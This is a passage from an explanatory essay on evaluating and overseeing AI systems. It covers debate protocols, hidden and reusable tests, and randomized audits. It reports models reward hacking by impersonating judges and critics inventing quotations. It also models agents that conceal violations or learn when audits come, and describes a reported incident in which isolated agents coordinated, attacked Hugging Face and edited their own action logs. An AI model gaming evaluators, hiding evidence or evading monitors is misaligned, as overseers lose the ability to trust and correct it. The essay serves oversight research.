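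The proof builds the estimator by repeatedly finding ways the prover could distinguish the estimator's probabilities from the true ones, then correcting them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this procedure "cannot be run", because each correction requires the true answers, which would take exponential computation to find. The theorem shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but not how to train one. For actual training, they suggest updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always faces something close to a best response.

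### How much the guarantee costs

A second theorem combines completeness and soundness. If η = ε/ρ^(d+1) and the assumptions hold, then at equilibrium the prover correctly answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of the questions.

If designers want 90% correct answers with stability 4 and depth 3, then ε is 0.02 and ρ^(d+1) is 4⁴ = 256, so η is 0.02/256 = 1/12,800. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 1/η², which is about 164 million.

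That is before the other terms. The full bound is proportional to

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question in bits. The term 2^(3q) comes from the estimator's need to give a probability for every combination of subclaims. With four subclaims per split, the terms other than n multiply to about 24 trillion. With twelve, as in the example of the drug studies, they come to about 10²¹. The size counts the elementary operations in the estimator, any of which may involve running the prover once.

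Raising the target from 90% to 99% makes 1/η² a hundred times larger, and each extra level makes it 16 times larger.

These figures are upper bounds from one method of proof, and a trained estimator might do well with far less. They still show when the protocol could be worthwhile. With four subclaims and three levels, the full argument has only 64 statements, so anyone could check them all. The protocol doesn't help with the million-step calculation either. Each split produces two halves that must both be right, so ρ is 2 and d is 20, and for 90% correct answers 1/η² alone is about 10¹⁶. Writing out a million steps takes far less work. The protocol has an advantage only when ρ is much smaller than q. With twelve subclaims at each of three levels, an opponent who picked subclaims at random would find a single flaw once in 1,728 debates. With stability 4, prover-estimator debate gives a useful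 training signal after on the order of 64 debates.

The theorem allows stability and provability to each fail on at most one question in 12,800. Training must also stop so close to the equilibrium that the prover and the estimator could each gain less than 1/12,800 per debate by changing strategy. These conditions don't look easy to confirm for a real system.

An honest prover with good arguments earns about 1/256 per debate, while a prover that is right half the time can earn only about half as much against a good estimator. A low average payoff therefore shows designers that something has gone wrong. A high payoff is weaker evidence that the debate is working, since a prover could also earn it by lying to a poor estimator.

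### Whether people answer the last question correctly

All these protocols end with a human answer, and the theorems define the correct conclusion as the one that human answers imply. If people are consistently wrong about some of the final questions, even two perfect debaters will reach the wrong conclusion. A prover that does well is therefore still a human simulator, though it simulates people who have had far more time to think than any real judge.

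Occasional errors could also have a large effect, because the last step carries the largest weight. If a person wrongly accepts a false statement that the estimator had confidently rejected, the prover gains nearly 1, as much as it would from 256 honest debates in the example above. The estimator constructed in the proof would predict such errors, but a trained one might not. The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate lists judges who answer some questions wrongly as an open problem.

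In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured how well people judge debates. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that few people know much about, such as mirror life, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken general belief. The judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single system argued for one statement and the judge could ask it questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance.

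The second debater helped, but 57.6% is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A weighted combination of several people's votes reached 65.3%. The result doesn't contradict the theorems, because participants judged whole debates, with turns of up to 100 words, instead of one small final question. But it suggests that designers can't assume answers will be reliable and will have to measure how reliable they are on the kind of question that ends their debates.

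AI judges did not benefit consistently. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop may be due to chance. In panels of similar judges that discussed the question, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than judges in a mistaken minority, but diverse panels showed the opposite pattern.

### Whether questions break into suitable parts

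Stability suits conclusions that rest on a lot of evidence, such as many findings in medicine. It is poorly suited to mathematical proofs, since one false step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a system prove its mathematical claims in Lean and debate only the rest. That would use each method where it is strong, if the main question can be separated this way.

Provability may be the harder requirement. The predictor in Christiano and colleagues' vault might correctly predict that a plan leads to a theft by using patterns learned from a great deal of data, without any chain of reasons that a person could follow. An honest prover would then have the right answer but no argument to present. If it had only fragile arguments, the protocol would reject it too. Nobody knows how many important questions have arguments that meet both conditions.

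### Whether one side stays honest

Debate also needs at least one honest side. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) calls this a strong assumption. The scoring gives each side a reason to expose the other's lies, but it can't rule out two copies of the same system cooperating against the judge.

Their main result concerns privacy. A company might want to show that a new drug molecule passes certain tests without revealing the molecule. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no protocol can do this for every such claim, even with an opponent and a judge who has plenty of time. In the hard cases, the only way to check a test result is to ask for the test again, and the request reveals the molecule. This limits debate about secret data, but it doesn't make false claims easier to defend, so the completeness and soundness results above still hold.

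They also describe a way to do without an honest opponent. If the expert who answers the questions digitally signs each answer, the system can prove that it holds genuine answers that lead to its conclusion, and the judge can check the proof quickly. But the expert still has to answer every question the argument raises, and when the expert is a person, that is the work debate was supposed to avoid.

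### What training has produced so far

The theorems describe an equilibrium that training might never reach. The most informative test so far is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. Training used only the judge's verdicts, but the researchers had the correct answers and could see when the judge was wrong.

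Without an opponent, the model's scores kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. It learned to insert text that impersonated the judge or an opponent. Such text appeared in about 90% of its answers a third of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by the 60% mark. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic that gained whatever reward the solver lost. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without debate and 77.3% with rewards based on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Accuracy also held steady after the peak, which is more useful than the higher peak because developers who lack the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

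Training the critic along with the solver seems to have been essential. In preliminary trials, debate against a fixed critic did no better than training without a critic, which fits the emphasis in prover-estimator debate on an opponent that keeps adapting.

The critic also learned to game the judge. When the researchers didn't limit the length of its criticism, it wrote longer and longer replies and won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was correct. A limit of 150 words or fewer prevented this but left the critic little room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution and claimed to have found errors that didn't exist. Letting the solver reply made up for much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will learn to game the judge unless designers restrict it.

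They also tested dishonest debaters by instructing the models to mislead the judge. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver became about as accurate as usual, even when the critic had received the same kind of instruction. This is mildly reassuring about the assumption that the opponent is honest, though training might not override a goal the model had acquired as easily as it overrode an instruction.

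Other experiments have had mixed results. In a similar experiment on easier mathematics, which Kenton and colleagues discuss, debate made the solver more accurate, but the critic's gaming of the judge got worse. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate without training helps a weak judge only when the critic is better than the judge at recognising correct answers.

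None of these tested obfuscation directly, because the solver gave a complete solution to a fairly short problem instead of breaking a huge argument into parts. When another group trained language models on prover-estimator debate itself in 2026, the models did not settle into the best responses the theory assumes.

Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train the critic. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too unlikely to change its verdict.

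## What an optimizer cannot learn about its evaluator

In prover-estimator debate, a liar gains nothing if it can't tell which part of its argument contains the flaw. Freivalds' test catches wrong matrix products because the evaluator draws its random vectors after the optimizer has answered. Both methods depend on the optimizer not knowing something. Cotra's argument depends on the opposite premise, that the system can predict where high-scoring behavior differs from what its designers intended.

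Designers can try to hide several things about an evaluation from a system. They can hide the rule. In the billing example, the company might not reveal which files its reviewer reads. They can publish the rule but leave part of it to chance, for instance by listing 1,000 renewal dates and having the tests pick 20 of them after the coding system submits its change. Or they can leave the system unsure whether a task is a test, by mixing test tasks with real ones that look the same.

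These protections fail in different ways. A system that learns which files the reviewer reads can use that knowledge on every later change and pass it on to other systems. Learning which 20 dates the tests picked yesterday doesn't help it today. Uncertainty about being watched lasts until the system finds a detail that reveals when it is being tested.

### Private and public coins

Suppose someone who can't tell red from green is holding two balls, and a friend claims that the balls have different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can always tell if the colours differ, but has to guess if the balls are identical. The chance of guessing right ten times in a row is only about 1 in 1,000.

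The coin has to stay private here, because a friend who saw it could answer correctly even if the balls were identical. But in 1986 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved that every interactive proof with private coins has a counterpart with public ones, in which the verifier immediately shows the prover each toss. The counterpart needs at most two extra rounds.

Their method turns the question into one about counting. In the mathematical version of the example, the prover claims that two network diagrams are really different, so that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Suppose each diagram has 1,000 distinct relabelled versions. If the claim is true, there are 2,000 versions in all. If it is false, the two sets of versions are the same, and there are only 1,000. The verifier then does the following in full view of the prover:

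1. It picks a random rule that assigns every possible diagram to one of 4,000 boxes.
2. It picks a box at random.
3. It asks the prover for a version of either diagram that belongs in that box.

If there are 2,000 versions, the prover can find one at least 37.5% of the time. If there are 1,000, it can find one at most 25% of the time, because the box is empty the rest of the time. After 1,000 repetitions, the verifier can tell the two cases apart with near certainty.

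The prover sees the rule and the box before it answers, but it makes its claim about the diagrams before it can know either. The verifier therefore needs a draw that nobody can predict when the prover makes its claim, but it doesn't need to keep the draw secret afterwards.

The theorem covers only yes-or-no claims with a precise meaning, and an honest prover may need far more computing power for the public version than for the private one. It doesn't imply that human raters could safely publish a list of their blind spots. Still, making random draws late is easier than keeping a secret forever, so the theorem is encouraging for designers who expect a capable system to find out how their evaluator works.

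The order matters in practice too. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026), which describes an auditing method, lists committing to the data after the draw as an attack. It also shows how much a cheat gains from extra draws. If an audit catches a bad item 10% of the time, a penalty of nine times the gain is enough to deter cheating. But if a cheat can secretly make five draws and submit the most favourable one, the audit catches the item only when all five draws would have caught it. That happens once in 100,000 times, so the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

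### How repeated scores reveal a hidden test

Designers can keep a test hidden if they use it only once, but with repeated use each score reveals a little more about the test. Suppose a test has 10,000 yes-or-no questions and participants see only their exact percentage score. A participant can change one answer and see whether the score goes up or down, which reveals the right answer to that question.

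Rounding scores to the nearest whole percentage point prevents this, but slower methods still work. A participant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 1,000 sheets of answers chosen by coin toss, most of which would score 50%. They would discard those, reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, and then answer each question by majority vote among the remaining sheets. The resulting answers would score about 60% on the hidden test, or about 80% with 10,000 sheets, but the method would do no better than chance on new questions. Training that simply reinforces whatever scores well can exploit a fixed test in a similar way.

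*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) measures in bits how much an optimizer has learned from a hidden test. If everything it has learned fits in k bits, its chance of finding an answer that wrongly passes the test is at most 2^k times what it was at the start. If that chance was one in a billion, it is still at most about one in 1,000 after 20 pass-or-fail results, but after 30 the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

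Designers can therefore make a test last longer by reporting less. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) introduces a method for machine-learning competitions, whose participants submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The method compares each entry with the participant's best so far. If the new entry is better by more than a fixed margin, the method reports the new score, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. With a margin of five percentage points, the participant with the coin tosses would learn almost nothing after the first sheet, because a later sheet would practically never beat it by that much.

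With that margin, the reported score can improve only about 20 times, however many entries a participant submits. This limits how many different sequences of reported scores are possible, and the proof shows that a large test is unlikely to be misleading in any of them. For k entries and n questions, the error is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the error can grow with the square root of k.

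For the test with 10,000 questions, the bound is about 16 percentage points after 1,000 entries, with 99% confidence. This guarantee is weak, because 1,000 sheets of coin tosses would inflate a score on an ordinary leaderboard by only about ten points. But after a million entries the bound rises only to about 19 points, while a million sheets of coin tosses would reveal nearly every answer on an ordinary leaderboard.

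The guarantee also assumes that participants don't pool their results. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant has several accounts, the number of questions the Ladder's guarantee requires grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Copies of an AI system that share what they learn from their scores are equivalent to several accounts held by one participant.

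Dwork and colleagues consider a researcher who explores an open set of data and confirms findings on a hidden set (a "holdout"). Their reusable holdout confirms a finding if the two sets roughly agree, and reveals nothing more. If they disagree, it gives the researcher a figure with random noise added. The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for limiting how much any answer depends on a single record. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) had already applied this technique to the same kind of problem. The number of questions the researcher can ask grows exponentially with the number of hidden examples, n, as long as no more than about n² of the findings turn out to be chance patterns in the open data. This is a sensible way to ration information, because people fishing for chance patterns use up the allowance much faster than careful researchers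 do.

Moritz Hardt and Jonathan Ullman, and later Thomas Steinke and Ullman, proved that such methods have a limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method using n examples can accurately answer more than about n² questions from an adversary who chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. For 10,000 examples, that is around 100 million questions, ignoring constants. The adversary in the proof already knows everything about the population the examples come from and learns only which examples are in the test. The Ladder avoids the limit because it scores only entries that are clearly better than the previous best.

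These results protect against a system that learns the quirks of a particular test, but they don't help with mistakes the evaluator would make on any test. Cotra's medieval scholars would reject the claim that the Earth goes round the Sun no matter how the Church sampled its questions, and Alex could predict this before receiving any scores. Hidden tests therefore conceal which cases the evaluator checks much better than they conceal what it gets wrong.

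### Rare audits and large penalties

In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (2026), the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden model an AI agent that knows exactly how its evaluator works and can hide what it has done. The agent's provider announces how often it will audit and how large the penalties are. The agent then chooses between an authorised action and a violation, and decides how much effort to put into concealment. Agents can be of different types, for example with some finding concealment easier than others.

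They prove that rare random audits make the authorised action the best response for every type of agent under three conditions:

- The evidence of a violation survives the agent's attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't learn the result of the audit draw before it acts.
- The provider can make the penalty as large as necessary, and isn't limited to withholding the reward for the task.

Suppose an agent gains 10 from a violation, the provider audits 2% of tasks, and an audit detects a violation 80% of the time. The provider then catches 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6% of violations, so the penalty must exceed 10/0.016 = 625 to deter them. (This is the earlier s/(1 + s) threshold from the designers' side, if the penalty includes the lost gain.) Few employees could pay a penalty of more than 60 times what they stood to gain, and few would take a job with that risk. The provider of an AI agent doesn't have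 this problem, because it writes the agent's training objective.

Concealment changes the calculation. Suppose the agent can also pay 3 to hide most of the evidence, or 6 to erase it completely.

| What the agent does | Cost to the agent | Chance that an audit detects the violation | Penalty needed with 2% audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides nothing | 0 | 80% | 625 |
| Hides most of the evidence | 3 | 20% | 1,750 |
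| Erases the evidence | 6 | 0% | No penalty is enough |

The penalty has to deter the agent from its best option, so the provider must find the option with the highest ratio of net gain to detection probability. Hiding most of the evidence leaves a net gain of 7 and a detection probability of 0.2, a ratio of 35. Dividing by the audit rate of 0.02 shows that the penalty must exceed 1,750. Erasing the evidence leaves a net gain of 4 and no chance of detection, so no penalty would deter it, even if the provider audited every task. If erasing the evidence reduced the agent's gain by 12 instead of 6, the agent would lose by doing it, and a penalty above 1,750 would be enough again.

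When an agent gains more from a violation than it loses by erasing the evidence, the provider has to protect the evidence, make concealment harder, or reduce the gain. Gans and Holden suggest that the provider could reduce the gain by giving credit for stopping. If an agent earned 5 for reporting that it couldn't do a task by authorised means, it would prefer that to the 4 it could make from a violation. But if a correct solution earned 10, an agent that thought it had less than an even chance of finding one would also prefer to stop, so the provider would lose some honest attempts at difficult tasks.

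### Why more audits can catch fewer violations

Now suppose that the agent can't erase the evidence but can hide most of it at a loss of 3, and that the penalty for being caught is 100. If the provider audits 4% of tasks, an agent that hides nothing loses 3.2 on average, while one that hides the evidence loses 3.8, including the 3 for hiding it. The agent therefore commits the violation without hiding the evidence, and the provider catches it 3.2% of the time.

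The provider then raises the audit rate to 10%. The agent would now lose 8 if it hid nothing, but only 5 if it hid the evidence. The violation is still worthwhile, so the agent commits it and hides the evidence. The provider catches it 2% of the time, which is less often than before, even though it runs more than twice as many audits. The agent stops committing the violation only when the audit rate exceeds 35%.

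Gans and Holden prove in general that stronger auditing can reduce the share of violators that a provider catches, because it deters some agents but leads those that continue to conceal more. Concealment can also harm other people. A fall in detected violations is therefore weak evidence of better behaviour unless the provider knows how well its agents can hide them.

### When the agent can learn the draw

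A penalty of 625 deters the agent that hides nothing only if the agent doesn't know whether an audit is coming. Suppose it can find out by giving up 4 units of payoff. It then commits the violation only when no audit is coming. If the provider audits 2% of tasks, the agent's average payoff is 10 × 0.98 − 4 = 5.8. It never incurs the penalty, so a larger penalty has no effect. If the provider audits a fraction p of tasks, finding out stops being worthwhile when 10(1 − p) ≤ 4, so the provider has to audit at least 60% of tasks, 30 times as many as before.

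Gans and Holden show that there is always such a minimum when the agent can learn the draw easily enough, and that a larger penalty doesn't lower it. Rare audits with severe penalties are the most vulnerable, because there is almost always an opportunity to cheat safely. As with public coins, the remedy is for the provider to pick tasks for audit only after the agent has finished them, so that the agent has no draw to discover.

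The agent also mustn't be able to influence the draw. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) studies reports about which factors affected a decision. When the audit rule gave more attention to factors that the report rated as important, a simulated agent that calculated its best response left out 36.9% of the factors. When the audits didn't depend on the report, it reported all of them truthfully. Real language models adapted to the audit rules much less without a table of the rewards, so this kind of calculation may be a poor description of what current models do without help.

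### Penalties that a model has to learn from experience

Large penalties may not work in training as they do in theory. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model against a reward model and audited a random share of its answers. In each audit, a better judge's score replaced the reward model's, and the language model received a penalty if the original score had been much too high. The researchers made the penalty larger when audits were rarer, keeping the audit rate times the penalty constant.

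Quality improved as audits became more frequent, whereas all these arrangements should have worked equally well if only the average penalty mattered. Independent judges preferred the trained model's answers to those of its starting version 66.6% of the time without audits, 67.2% with a 2% audit rate and very large penalties, and 71.4% with a 20% audit rate and small penalties. The researchers think that rare, very large penalties made training erratic because a few penalized answers dominated each update.

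The models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters and learned by trial and error, while Gans and Holden's agent knows the odds in advance. A system that models its evaluator might respond to a penalty it has never received. But developers still have to train that system, and training worked poorly here when penalties were large but rare, like a penalty of 625 on 1.6% of violations.

Wang, Du and colleagues also tested an audit that checked every answer on which two reward models disagreed by more than a fixed threshold. The disagreement fell just below the threshold slightly more often than expected, as if the model had learned to avoid crossing it, but the difference from random audits could be due to chance.

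### Deliberately unclear incentives

A provider could also keep the agent unsure about what the evaluator values. Holden studied this earlier with the economists Florian Ederer and Margaret Meyer, in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018). In their model, an employer wants a worker to do two jobs, and only the worker knows which is easier. If the employer pays the same for both, the worker concentrates on the easier one.

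In one scheme that Ederer, Holden and Meyer study, the employer picks at random which job will count for more and doesn't tell the worker. A worker who dislikes risk divides effort more evenly, to avoid neglecting the job that turns out to count for more. A worker who cares only about average pay still concentrates on the easier job, since both jobs pay the same on average. Opacity therefore works because the worker dislikes risk, and the employer has to compensate the worker for bearing that risk. They find that opacity is most useful when the employer badly needs both jobs done, the worker strongly dislikes risk, and the worker only slightly prefers one job to the other.

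Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes a model towards a high average score, so it gives the model little reason to avoid risk. Uncertain weights might therefore do almost nothing to stop it from neglecting part of its work. Gans and Holden point out that a provider could choose how sensitive an agent is to risk. Greater sensitivity would make exploits less attractive, but it could also make the agent put more effort into hiding them. Random audits have an advantage because a large enough penalty deters even an agent that cares only about its average score.

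### Not knowing whether anyone is watching

In Kovařík and colleagues' coding-assistant example, a misaligned system that can't tell tests from real use does best to misbehave only rarely. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* uses a similar model to argue that hiding which tasks are tests both exposes misaligned agents and makes them behave better. According to a summary of this work on Oxford Talks, adding more tests strengthens both effects.

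This protection needs no penalties, but it requires tests that the system can't distinguish from real use, and a few recognisable real tasks are enough to undermine it. Random audits of real work avoid this problem because the system can know that a task is real, as long as it can't know whether someone will examine the work later.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that Cotra described learned a lot about their evaluator and still misunderstood it. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark where an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and bring back a hidden string as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), to which Cotra contributed, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Many of these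 agents had impossible tasks, because the specified weakness didn't allow a break-in.

Within hours, the agents found a cheat that produced the right strings without breaking in. But they had read the paper about the benchmark and expected the scorer to check the record of their actions and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented this check, and the strings alone would have earned a passing score.

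About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the scorer worked, and less for answers. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied also showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% made small changes to them.

Gans and Holden use their three conditions to explain what went wrong. The condition on evidence held, because evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to tamper with it. The condition on penalties failed, because the agents expected at worst to be disqualified, which would lose them only the credit for a task they couldn't solve anyway. Since stopping earned nothing, an unauthorised attempt was never worse than stopping. Agents that believed they had already disqualified themselves could lose nothing more by continuing. Gans and Holden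 suggest a further penalty for continuing after a violation, as long as continuing leaves evidence or is hard to hide.

The condition on the draw failed too, because OpenAI had chosen the scorer in advance, which made it worth investigating. The agents also shared the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others learn about the scorer. If 100 agents face the same draw and equally share the loss of 4 from investigating, each loses only 0.04, and the minimum audit rate in the example above rises from 60% to 99.6%. Sharing wouldn't have helped if OpenAI had made a separate draw for each agent after it finished, because no agent could have learned about its own draw from another's.

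The incident is strong evidence that current agents will put great effort into modeling an evaluator. It is much weaker evidence that they can do so accurately, since hundreds of agents worked together for days and were still wrong about how the evaluator scored them.

### Mistaken beliefs about the evaluator

The agents' mistake partly protected OpenAI's scores, because agents with a working cheat thought it would fail. The mistake also gave them a reason to attack another company. Which effect matters more probably depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that expects a strict check has more reason to solve the task honestly if it can. If the task is impossible and stopping earns nothing, the agent can only fail or try to defeat the check.

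The agents made another mistake that helped the investigators. They did little to disguise their written reasoning, although a scorer with their full transcripts could have read it, and METR learned much about their motives from it. METR doesn't know why the agents overlooked this risk, and future agents may not make the same mistake.

Mistakes can also make an agent expect too little oversight. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data, concludes that nobody is keeping logs, and misbehaves while a monitor is in fact watching. Suppose again that a violation gains 10, the penalty is 100, and an audit detects 80% of violations. Auditing 20% of tasks should be enough to deter the agent, because the average penalty of 16 is more than the gain. But an agent that thinks the audit rate is 5% expects an average penalty of only 4, so it commits the violation, and the provider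 fails to catch it 84% of the time.

An audit deters an agent only to the extent that the agent expects to be audited. Providers that audit often should therefore publish the rate and let agents verify it. Keeping the rate secret helps only if agents overestimate it when they aren't told, and a more capable agent that sees more results is less likely to keep doing so. Even if an agent knows the rate, it cannot predict which actions will be audited when the provider picks them at random after the agent has acted, no matter how capable the agent becomes.
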